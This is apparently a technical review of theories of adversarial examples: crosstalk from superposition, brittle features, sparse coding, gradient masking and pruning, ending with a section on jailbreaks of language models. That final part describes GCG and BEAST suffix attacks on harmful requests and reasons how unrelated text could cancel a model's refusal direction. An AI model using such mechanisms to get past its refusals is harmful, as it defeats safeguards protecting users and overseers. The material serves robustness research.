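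### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a classifier that computes a single score w·x + b, where x lists the n pixels of an image. A change η to the image alters the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best attack raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by

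w·η = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

If each of n pixels changes by ε, with signs chosen to match those of the weights, the weighted sum changes by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. This change grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the signs are random and the weights all have the same size, the change is typically only εm√n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, chosen signs are therefore 28 times as effective as random ones.

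Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind, logistic regression, to distinguish 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits but 99% of attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

This classifier has one readout and no hidden layer, so its single learned direction has no other direction to overlap with. Adversarial examples therefore don't require superposition. The classifier does compress 784 features, the pixels, into one dimension, but this isn't superposition, because superposition also requires that each feature can be approximately recovered, and 784 pixels can't be recovered from one score.

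The expression ε‖w‖₁ has the same form as the earlier formula for chosen crosstalk, δ Σ|vⱼ·vᵢ|, with weights in place of overlaps, so crosstalk is a special case of linear accumulation. Giving every feature its own dimension would remove the crosstalk but leave the classifier of 3s and 7s as fragile as before.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that components such as ReLUs make deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this assumption. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The path from an image to its attacked version crossed many regions, and attack directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. So the network is not exactly linear around an image, but it may still be nearly linear if its slope changes little from one region to the next.

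### Predictive but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They call any function f from inputs to numbers a "feature", whether or not a network stores it as a direction. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including those too faint for people to notice.

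Their main experiment tests whether attacks contain such features:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly so that a trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network only on images made this way, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

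| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, a network that learned from the visible content would give every ordinary dog the same wrong label. The network reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the small changes must have carried real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of these features only in supervised image classification.

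Gorton and Lewis instead interpret the result as suggesting that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", where a circuit is a part of the network that performs a particular computation. The best attack in the toy classification task makes this plausible, because it also changes the inputs that are real evidence for the source and target classes. With 90 classes in random directions in 30 dimensions, about a quarter of the attack's squared length falls on these inputs, and a new network could learn from that part. The rest falls on unrelated classes.

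On this interpretation, networks trained on attacks should learn less from them as overlap increases, because more of each attack falls on unrelated classes. Ilyas and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect this. Gorton and Lewis do not test their interpretation.

### Attacks that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made attacks that rarely work on networks other than the one attacked. Each step moves the image towards the wrong class for the attacked network while keeping it in the right class for ten other networks trained on the same data. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, these attacks fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. PGD attacks fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and the new one 52.1% of the time.

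Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment, giving all images in a class the same wrong label. A network trained on PGD's images reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary images, while one trained on images from the new attacks reached 2.5%. The second network had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

Nakkiran also constructed data with no brittle features. Every image is almost entirely black or white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. Overfitting can therefore also cause adversarial examples.

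Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that brittle features cause all adversarial examples. They added that Nakkiran's attacks support their explanation of transfer, because models trained on the adversarial examples that did not transfer also failed to learn to classify ordinary images.

The crosstalk account is consistent with both attacks that transfer between networks and attacks that don't. Whether separately trained toy networks develop similar overlaps depends on the data, so attacks that exploit these overlaps may or may not transfer. Neither result is therefore strong evidence for crosstalk.

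In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common the two kinds are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting points. They then measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average output, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the class had changed. A value near 0 indicates a weakness of the attacked network alone, which Crawford and colleagues call a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks with values below 0.1 for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

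| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much. It removed many of the bugs, but the smallest change to the image that altered the predictive features stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. The networks therefore have at least two weaknesses, and fixing one can leave the other in place.

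The measure distinguishes shared weaknesses from individual ones, but crosstalk could cause either kind. If all five networks learned the same overlaps, the measure would classify an attack on those overlaps as using features of the data.

Elimadi tries to combine the crosstalk account with that of Ilyas and colleagues by treating the weak features that adversarial training removed from a toy network as non-robust features in their sense. However, the network reconstructs its input, so there are no class labels for a feature to predict. The evidence that the removed features interfere more than the others is also weak, because the comparison first rescales all feature directions to the same length. The removed features originally had lengths below 0.01, too short to have much effect in the network, so their interference after rescaling is little evidence of why training removed them.

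### High-dimensional geometry

In a high-dimensional space, even rare errors can be close to almost every input. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. The errors are farthest from the other inputs, on average, if they all lie in a single cap of the sphere. Even then, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is about 0.07, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart.

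In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound of this kind for a simple data set. The bound relates the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error, and it needs no assumption about features. But natural images, unlike the points in that data set, are not spread evenly over a sphere. People also see the same high-dimensional images without being fooled, so the number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation.

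Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead measured the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set much as Krotov and Hopfield produced rubbish images, by changing random noise until the network was confident. They then calculated the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

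where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio equals the number of directions if the samples vary equally in all of them.

The participation ratio was about 10 for natural images of one class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the image space, which puts every image close to every class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the sets had fewer dimensions.

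The correlation may be partly built into the method. If a tiny change makes the network confident about a noise image, the resulting sample is still almost the original noise, which varies in every direction. A fragile network will therefore get a high participation ratio, whatever made it fragile. Salvatore and colleagues also model the set as an ellipsoid. In that model, raising the number of dimensions to its maximum reduces the squared distance to a random image from about 500 to 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the length of a standard attack of 8/255 per pixel, so the model does not by itself explain why such small attacks succeed.

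### Weights that amplify a few directions

A weight matrix can stretch some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖². If this sum is 100, the matrix could have 100 singular values of 1, in which case it never lengthens a change to the input. It could also have four nonzero singular values of 5, and then it makes some changes five times as long. In general, k equal nonzero singular values are each ‖W‖/√k, so concentrating the same total in fewer directions gives an attacker more amplification.

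Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this idea on a network with one hidden layer. They pushed the weights towards having a few large singular values while holding the sum of squared weights fixed. As they pushed harder, robust accuracy dropped sharply, and attacks aligned more with the directions the weights amplified most and changed the hidden layer more. They found similar declines in larger image classifiers, including adversarially trained ones.

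Their most distinctive result is about universal attacks, single changes that fool a network on many different images. Networks were easier to attack when their weights were larger or were concentrated in a few rows of the matrix, but only concentration made them vulnerable to universal attacks. This fits the mechanism, because the amplified directions are the same for every image.

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, seem to contradict this. They found that adversarial training favours weights with few large singular values, and that encouraging such weights, together with sparsity, improves robustness. The size of the weights may explain the difference. The penalty that removes small singular values also shrinks the large ones, which reduces amplification. Barsbey and colleagues prevented this in their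 first experiment by keeping the total fixed.

Crosstalk and amplification can be the same effect. If M feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over d dimensions, the matrix they form has d singular values all equal to √(M/d), which is also the factor by which crosstalk strengthens an attack of limited length.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations on four familiar observations. "Predicts" means that the observation follows from the explanation without much further assumption, while "accommodates" means that the explanation needs an additional assumption to account for the observation.

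| Explanation | Attacks transfer between networks | Attacks look like noise | Robustness costs accuracy | Robust networks are easier to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accumulation | Predicts for linear models | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates |
| Brittle features | Predicts | Accommodates | Predicts | Predicts |
| High-dimensional geometry | No prediction | Accommodates | No prediction | Accommodates |
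| Amplifying weights | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Crosstalk | Accommodates | Predicts | Predicts if capacity is limited | Predicts if superposition falls |

The brittle-features account explains transfer best, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues also tested a more specific prediction. They trained five network designs on mislabelled adversarial images made for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's attacks when trained normally. The crosstalk account can explain transfer only if the networks also have similar overlaps, as the toy networks trained on correlated data did.

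Crosstalk is the most direct explanation of why attacks look noisy, since an attack combines features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. But the attack on the single-score classifier of 3s and 7s was also unrecognizable to people. Limiting the change per pixel also contributes to the noisy look, because the best attack on a linear score changes every pixel with a nonzero weight by the maximum allowed. The appearance of an attack is therefore weak evidence for any of the explanations.

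Giving up brittle but useful features should reduce accuracy, whereas giving up superposition should do so only if the network lacks room for its features. On the crosstalk account, the loss of accuracy should therefore be smaller in wider networks. The loss doesn't always occur, since Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. If anything, Gilmer and colleagues' bound suggests that accuracy and robustness can improve together, because fewer errors allow a greater distance to the nearest one.

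"Interpretable" has two meanings here. Ilyas and colleagues apply it to gradients. They proved, for a simple two-class model, that adversarial training can bring the gradient closer to the direction from one class to the other, so changes along the gradient look more meaningful. Gorton and Lewis apply it to neurons that each represent a single feature, which they predict will become more common as superposition decreases. That prediction is less certain because Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the number of effective features.

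### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The hardest test is to change the overlaps between features while keeping everything else that affects robustness the same. Barsbey and colleagues controlled the size of the weights but not the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues varied the width, which changes both rank and overlap, though they point out that two heads of the same rank can have different interference.

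The earlier example of three classes in a plane illustrates their point. The matrix has rank 2 and singular values of √2 and 1 whether the third direction is (1, −1)/√2 or (1, 1)/√2. But an attack of length ε can shift the margin between the first two classes by 2ε in the first arrangement and only 1.4ε in the second. Rank and amplification therefore do not fully determine how well an attack works.

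However, the second arrangement misclassifies the input (0.9, 1, 0) even without an attack, giving the third class a score of 1.34. A fair experiment would have to compare arrangements with the same accuracy on ordinary inputs, the same rank, and the same amplification from pixels to the hidden layer. If robust accuracy still changed with the overlaps, crosstalk would have an effect of its own.

A simpler test would be to train several networks on the same images, with their class directions fixed beforehand in different arrangements, and measure how well attacks transfer between them. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and brittle in one where it interferes with them. If they are right, attacks should transfer less between networks with different arrangements, whereas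 the arrangement should make little difference if attacks mainly use brittle features of the images.

A researcher could test Gorton and Lewis's interpretation of the mislabelling experiment by repeating it in the toy classification task. The researcher would attack networks of different widths, train new networks on the mislabelled inputs, and measure how much they learn about the true classes. Every number in the task's input is known evidence for one class, so the researcher could also remove the part of each attack that falls on the source and target classes. If the new networks still learned the true classes, they would have to be learning from the interference.

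## Sparse representation and robustness

Premise 6 of the crosstalk account predicts that a network with less overlap, or with sparser representations, would be more robust. The prediction is hard to test because researchers use the word "sparse" for at least four different properties:

- A stored pattern is sparse if few of its units are active. The fraction of active units is the coding level f.
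- Data are sparse if few features are present in each input.
- A layer is sparse if few of its units are active for each input.
- A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the data are sparse because an input contains only 20 features, but the layer is not sparse because each of those features changes nearly all of the 1,000 activations. Similarly, most of a network's units can still be active after an engineer sets 90% of its weights to zero.

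### Crosstalk between sparse patterns

The simplest memory for sparse patterns is older than Hopfield's. Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) proposed it in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* as an alternative to the idea that the brain stores memories like a hologram. It is a grid of N input lines and N output lines, with an on-off switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, one activates M input lines and M output lines and turns on each switch where two active lines cross. To recall the output pattern, one activates the same M input lines, and each output line that receives a pulse from all of them fires.

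The correct output lines always fire, because storage turned on all the switches they need. Crosstalk can only make extra lines fire. If a fraction p of all switches is on, the probability that a wrong line has all M of its switches on is about p^M.

Sparse patterns keep p low. If half of the lines are active in each pattern, one pair turns on a quarter of the switches, and three pairs turn on more than half. If only 1% of the lines are active, a pair turns on one switch in 10,000, and it takes about 6,900 pairs to turn on half.

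*Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) derives the capacity by allowing one wrong line per recalled pattern, so that Np^M = 1, where p is the fraction of switches that are on. The memory stores the most information when half the switches are on, which gives M = log₂N. It then holds 0.69(N/M)² pairs. Each output pattern carries roughly M log₂N = M² bits, so the total is 0.69N² bits, or 0.69 bits per switch.

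With 1,000 lines, M is about 10 and the memory holds about 6,900 pairs, compared with 138 patterns for a Hopfield network of 1,000 units. But a sparse pattern, which is a choice of 10 lines out of 1,000, carries only 78 bits, whereas a dense pattern carries 1,000 bits. The sparse memory therefore holds 50 times as many patterns but only about four times as much information.

The limit of 0.69 bits per switch applies to very large memories and depends on the standard of success. Willshaw calculated that a memory with 1,024 lines reaches 76% of this limit, or about 0.53 bits per switch. Palm calculated that a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 switches can store more than 688,000 bits, close to the limit. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, note that the limit falls to a third if every stored pattern must be exactly right. According to Willshaw,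 the limit also halves if the memory has to complete a pattern from part of it.

### Capacity at low coding levels

Sparse patterns also raise the capacity of a network with graded weights. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, review a rule that Tsodyks and Feigelman introduced in 1988. If ηᵢ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the weights are

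Jᵢⱼ = (1/(Nf(1 − f))) Σ (ηᵢ − f)(ηⱼ − f), with the sum running over the P patterns.

Subtracting f removes the constant push that patterns with the same average activity would otherwise give one another. When the network is in one of its patterns, the signal is 1 − f on units that should be active and −f on the others, so the two groups are always 1 apart. The crosstalk from the other patterns has a variance of

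P · f(1 − f) · Nf · f(1 − f) / (N²f²(1 − f)²) = αf.

In this formula, the first f(1 − f) is the variance of one bit at the receiving unit, and Nf is the number of active units that send it a signal. When the network stores one pattern per unit, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.71 for f = 0.5 and 0.1 for f = 0.01. It is smaller at f = 0.01 because most units are silent and contribute nothing to it.

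The capacity follows from the number of units that wrongly become active. If the threshold lies a distance θ above the signal on inactive units, the share of these units that cross it is Φ(−θ/√(αf)), which is roughly exp(−θ²/(2αf)). This share must stay below f, or the wrong units will outnumber the right ones. Setting the two equal gives

α = θ²/(2f|ln f|).

As patterns become extremely sparse, the best θ approaches 1 and the capacity approaches 1/(2f|ln f|), as Tsodyks and Feigelman found. No choice of weights gives a higher capacity in this limit.

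For f = 0.01, the limiting formula gives 10.9 patterns per unit. Feng and Brunel showed that networks approach the limit extremely slowly, because the threshold must also leave a margin for crosstalk on the units that should be active. Their correction puts the best θ at about 0.61 for f = 0.01, which reduces the capacity to about 4 patterns per unit. That is nearly 30 times the Hopfield network's 0.138, but each unit of such a pattern carries only 0.08 bits, so the network stores 2.4 times as much information per weight.

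### Errors in a sparse memory

A memory filled to this capacity has little protection against errors. Dubreuil and colleagues point out that when Willshaw's memory is full, the basin of attraction of every pattern shrinks to nothing. Willshaw calculated how much less the memory can hold when its cues are inaccurate. The figures in the table are for a million lines and random errors, with the best pattern size and number of patterns for each case.

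| Correct input lines that are active | Active input lines that are correct | Bits stored per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.06 |

Extra active lines do more harm than missing ones, which favours an attacker who can add activity. In the full memory with 1,000 lines, half the switches are on and an output line needs ten pulses to fire. A correct cue already sends five pulses to a typical wrong line, so an attacker can make any such line fire by activating five more input lines whose switches to it are on.

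The attack requires a larger change to the input if the memory is nearly empty. With 138 stored pairs, only 1.4% of the switches are on, and a wrong line usually receives no pulses. The attacker has to activate about ten more input lines, the equivalent of adding a second complete cue. A quarter of the output lines belong to no stored pattern, so no input can make them fire. Sparse patterns therefore improve robustness if the memory stores no more of them than it would dense ones, but the benefit disappears if the designer uses the lower crosstalk to store more patterns.

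The comparison with dense patterns also depends on how one measures the size of the attack. Two random patterns of 1,000 units differ in about 500 places if they are dense but in only 20 if each has ten active units. An attacker can therefore reach a state equally far from both with 250 flips if the patterns are dense and ten if they are sparse. But the two changes are equally large relative to the length of the pattern vector.

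### How networks use the room that sparsity creates

The same trade-off applies to sparse features. An input with fewer active features produces less crosstalk if the number of stored features is fixed. But the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and of Gorton and Lewis could store more features, and in these networks sparser data led to more superposition and greater vulnerability.

In the earlier example, 20 active features produce crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.14, and about two of the 10,000 features wrongly cross a threshold of 0.5. If inputs contained only 15 active features, the standard deviation would fall to 0.12, and the network could store about 90,000 features and still make only about two such errors on an ordinary input. But the factor √(M/d), by which crosstalk strengthens an attack of limited length, would triple from 3.2 to 9.5.

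Activating fewer of the same 10,000 features doesn't reduce the crosstalk from an attack that changes all of them slightly, unless an earlier threshold restricts the attacker to features that are already present.

Engineers can choose how a network represents dogs or car wheels, for instance by limiting the number of active units or removing weights, but not how often they appear in photographs.

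### Sparse coding

A sparse-coding layer looks for a short list of features that explains its input x. It chooses strengths aⱼ to minimize

½|x − Σ aⱼvⱼ|² + λ Σ|aⱼ|,

where the vⱼ are the feature directions and λ sets the penalty for using features. Unlike a ReLU layer, it makes features compete, because once one feature has explained part of the input, an overlapping feature has less left to explain.

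For example, suppose two directions overlap by 0.5 and the input is exactly v₁. The ordinary readouts are 1 and 0.5. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.6 reduces them to 0.4 and 0, and sparse coding with λ = 0.6 gives the same result. The two layers differ in how easily an attacker can make the second feature appear. In the ReLU layer, a change of length 0.1 along v₂ is enough. In the sparse-coding layer, the second feature stays at zero as long as

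0.5λ + (v₂ − 0.5v₁)·e < λ,

where e is the change to the input. The vector v₂ − 0.5v₁ has a length of 0.87, so the attacker needs a change of at least 0.35. The competition has removed most of the crosstalk from the readout before the attack begins.

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, found that this competition protected networks better than a separate nonlinearity on each unit. It also made successful attacks look more like the features they imitated. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, used the distance between inactive features and their thresholds to certify that no attack within the limit can change a classifier's answer.

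The protection weakens when similar features are active together. If two active directions overlap by 0.5, an input change of length ε can change the list of strengths by up to 1.4ε. With an overlap of 0.98, this limit rises to 7ε, because the layer has to divide the input between two nearly identical directions. The pseudo-inverse rule for Hopfield networks has the same weakness.

### Winner-take-all layers

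One way to make a layer sparse with less computation is to keep only its largest activations. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the ReLUs in several image classifiers with a function that keeps the k largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. They set k to a fixed share γ of the layer's units. Training became slow when γ was 0.2 or less, so they reached those values by lowering γ in small steps.

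On the crosstalk account, such a layer could help by reducing the overlap between unrelated inputs. If units are simply on or off, two random activation patterns overlap by 0.5 when half the units are active and by 0.1 when a tenth are. Xiao and colleagues, however, designed the layer to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to eliminate them.

Suppose two units have activations of 2.00 and 1.99, the layer keeps only the larger, and the next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −3. The output is 6. If a tiny change to the input reverses the order of the activations, the output jumps to about −6. A ReLU causes no such jump, because a unit's activation is already zero when the ReLU switches it off. Xiao and colleagues proved that the jumps lie closer together in wider layers, and argued that smaller values of γ make the jumps larger. A gradient describes how the output changes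 only between jumps, so it gives no information about the output on the other side of a jump.

In tests on three families of classifier, with and without adversarial training, the winner-take-all networks were always more robust than ReLU networks to PGD and several other attacks that use the network's weights.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke this defence and 12 others using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Most of the defences had already faced attacks that the defences' inventors considered adaptive, but the stronger attacks substantially reduced the robust accuracy of all 13. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the attack on winner-take-all networks used 400 PGD steps and averaging to estimate the gradient more accurately.

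### How hidden gradients make a defence look strong

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the limit, or because the attack could not find one. A defence that only hides the gradient (gradient masking) can therefore get a high robust accuracy without making the network more robust.

Take a loss that depends on a single number x between 0 and 1:

L(x) = ⌊100x⌋/50 − x,

where ⌊100x⌋ is 100x rounded down. The loss slopes downwards almost everywhere, with a gradient of −1, but jumps up by 0.02 at every hundredth. It therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. PGD follows the gradient and moves left, although the attacker should move right. Smaller steps or a more precise gradient don't help. An attacker who compares the loss at two points 0.1 apart finds an average slope of +1 and moves in the right direction.

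Another method is to run the real network forwards but calculate the gradient as if the discontinuous part were a smooth function. Xiao and colleagues argued that this would fail against their design because the errors would accumulate from layer to layer. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker can sometimes do without gradients and search using only the network's output scores.

Adversarial training doesn't repair a defence of this kind. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training, including some with winner-take-all, were less robust than adversarial training alone.

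Sparse networks are prone to unintentional gradient masking because inactive ReLUs pass back no gradient, as in the sparsest toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. A researcher who reports that a sparse network resists PGD should therefore also test it with more steps, larger changes to the image and attacks that don't use gradients. The gradient is probably misleading if an attack without gradients succeeds more often than PGD, or if PGD still fails when allowed to replace the whole image.

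A better attack can overturn a claim that a network is robust, but not a demonstration that it is fragile.

### A sparse layer inside a language model

In a more recent experiment on sparse activations, the attack passed through the sparse layer. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a pretrained sparse autoencoder into one middle layer of each of six language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, without changing the models' own weights. The later layers then received the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations, much as one step of recall replaces a corrupted state with something closer to a stored pattern.

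Saiyed and colleagues attacked the models with two methods that add 20 tokens to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients to choose the tokens, and BEAST searches by trying out continuations. When the tokens were optimized for the model under attack, the autoencoder reduced the median success rate of GCG from 55% to 19% and that of BEAST from 19% to 10%. BEAST doesn't use gradients, so masking can't easily explain why it also became less successful. Masking could still explain part of the reduction for GCG, because most of the autoencoder's features are at zero and pass back no gradient. GCG ran for 500 steps in each case, and a longer search might recover some of its success. Saiyed and colleagues call the attacks adaptive in the main text, but in one caption they describe the same numbers as results for transferred attacks.

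They also varied the autoencoder's sparsity in one model, Gemma-2 9B. Here they used only transferred attacks, which they optimized for one version of the model and tested on the other.

| Active features per token, on average | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks made for the ordinary model on the sparse one | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Success of attacks made for the sparse model on the ordinary one | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

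With fewer active features, the autoencoder blocked more of the attacks made for the ordinary model. This is the clearest relationship between activation sparsity and resistance to attack in a large network, but it doesn't show that the sparsest version would best resist an attacker who knew about the autoencoder.

Less crosstalk is only one possible reason for the trend. An autoencoder limited to 11 features per token loses more information than one that can use 310, and the lost information may include what made the attack work. Adding noise with the same reconstruction error would help separate the two explanations. Losing information can also make ordinary answers worse, and Saiyed and colleagues found that the balance between defence and usefulness depends on the layer.

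### Networks with few weights

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually the smallest ones, to save memory and computing time. Its effect on robustness depends partly on the attack. Consider a linear classifier with 784 weights, of which 100 have a size of 1 and 684 have a size of 0.1, and suppose that the evidence in each pixel is proportional to its weight. The small weights supply only 6% of the signal. If an attacker can change every pixel by ε, the attack can move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the small weights account for 41% of that sum. Removing them therefore increases the change per pixel that the classifier can tolerate by 58%. But if the attack is limited by its total Euclidean length, removing them makes the classifier about 3% less robust.

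Adversarial training produces a similar difference. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount makes the gradient with respect to the image sparser, so fewer pixels strongly influence the loss. Even mild training had this effect, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. Neither weight decay nor training against attacks that limit the length of the whole perturbation increased sparsity on the measure used for this comparison. Sparse gradients therefore seem to result from training against one type of attack rather than being a general property of robust networks.

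Early experiments with pruning gave mixed results. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that moderate pruning made deep networks more robust but excessive pruning made them less so. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) combined pruning with adversarial training to shrink a large network while preserving its robustness. Training an equally small network from scratch gave neither high accuracy nor high robustness. This suggests that pruning can preserve robustness that a large network has already learned, not that having fewer weights creates it.

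*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removes the 80% of a network's weights that respond most to differences between types of image. On two image datasets, the pruned network was more accurate than the dense one at nearly every tested strength of a single-step attack and of PGD. Pruning doesn't create jumps in the network's output as a winner-take-all layer does, so these results are less likely to come from gradient masking. But the two networks were also trained differently, and the paper's explanation, that attacks exploit the same weights that pruning removes, is still a hypothesis.

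### Weights concentrated in a few units

Both the number and the pattern of the remaining weights matter. Barsbey and colleagues (see the previous section) also studied networks in which a few units hold most of the weight. Engineers like such networks because they can delete the other units.

When each input can change by at most ε, the sum of a unit's absolute weights again determines how far an attacker can move it. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each with 100 weights of 0.1, so the sum for each unit is 10. If the layer instead concentrates the same total of squared weights in four units, each of their weights is 0.5 and each sum is 50, so the attacker can move those four units five times as far.

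Barsbey and colleagues pushed several kinds of image classifier towards this structure and attacked them with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Robust accuracy fell as the weights became more concentrated, even relative to accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall but did not remove the difference. The weakness also carried over to a new task when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze all but its last layer and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10.

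They then deleted units from adversarially trained networks. A network trained to have concentrated weights kept much more of its accuracy and robustness under heavy pruning than an ordinary one, but it was never more accurate or more robust than the unpruned ordinary network. Further training after pruning reduced robustness much faster than ordinary accuracy.

These experiments suggest why moderate and heavy pruning can have opposite effects. The usual penalty for making a network use few units also shrinks its weights, which reduces amplification. Barsbey and colleagues found that the harm from concentration eventually outweighs this benefit. They could reduce the harm by keeping the largest units similar in size and pruning some layers less than others.

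None of this depends on crosstalk between features, and pruning can increase their overlap. In the earlier example of three classes in a plane, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. Setting the second component of the third direction to zero removes a weight, but it also makes the third direction point the same way as the first. Their overlap rises from 0.71 to 1, and the network can no longer distinguish the first feature from the third. A pruning experiment can therefore test premise 6 only if it also measures how the overlaps between features change.

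## Jailbreaks of language models

Researchers developed the crosstalk account for small changes to images, but a jailbreak doesn't have to be small. Premise 4 is therefore easier to satisfy, since the attacker can switch whole features on rather than change them slightly. However, a jailbreak may work because the added text changes how the model interprets the request, in which case crosstalk isn't needed to explain it.

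### Predictions for prompts

According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), refusal in a range of open chat models depends on one direction in the activations. If a later layer reads refusal by projecting the activation vector h onto this direction v_R, it gets

v_R·h = a_R + Σ aⱼ(v_R·vⱼ), with the sum running over all other features.

Here a_R is the strength with which the request itself activates refusal, and the sum is crosstalk. In the earlier example with 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the ten features with the most negative overlaps each have an overlap of about −0.11. Text that activated each of these features at strength 1 would lower the readout by about 1, which would cancel a refusal signal of 1 whatever the features meant.

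The account therefore predicts that text unrelated to a request can shift the model's readout of harm or refusal, and that the size of the shift can be predicted from feature overlaps measured beforehand. About half of unrelated features should raise the readout, so some irrelevant text should also make a model refuse harmless requests. The same text should have similar effects on models whose features overlap in similar ways, just as attacks transferred between Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks when the networks had similar feature arrangements.

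The word "unrelated" is essential here because training may teach a model that violence in a novel is usually acceptable, which would give it a negative weight from fiction to refusal. The model would still need this weight even if every feature had its own dimension.

### Interference between unrelated features

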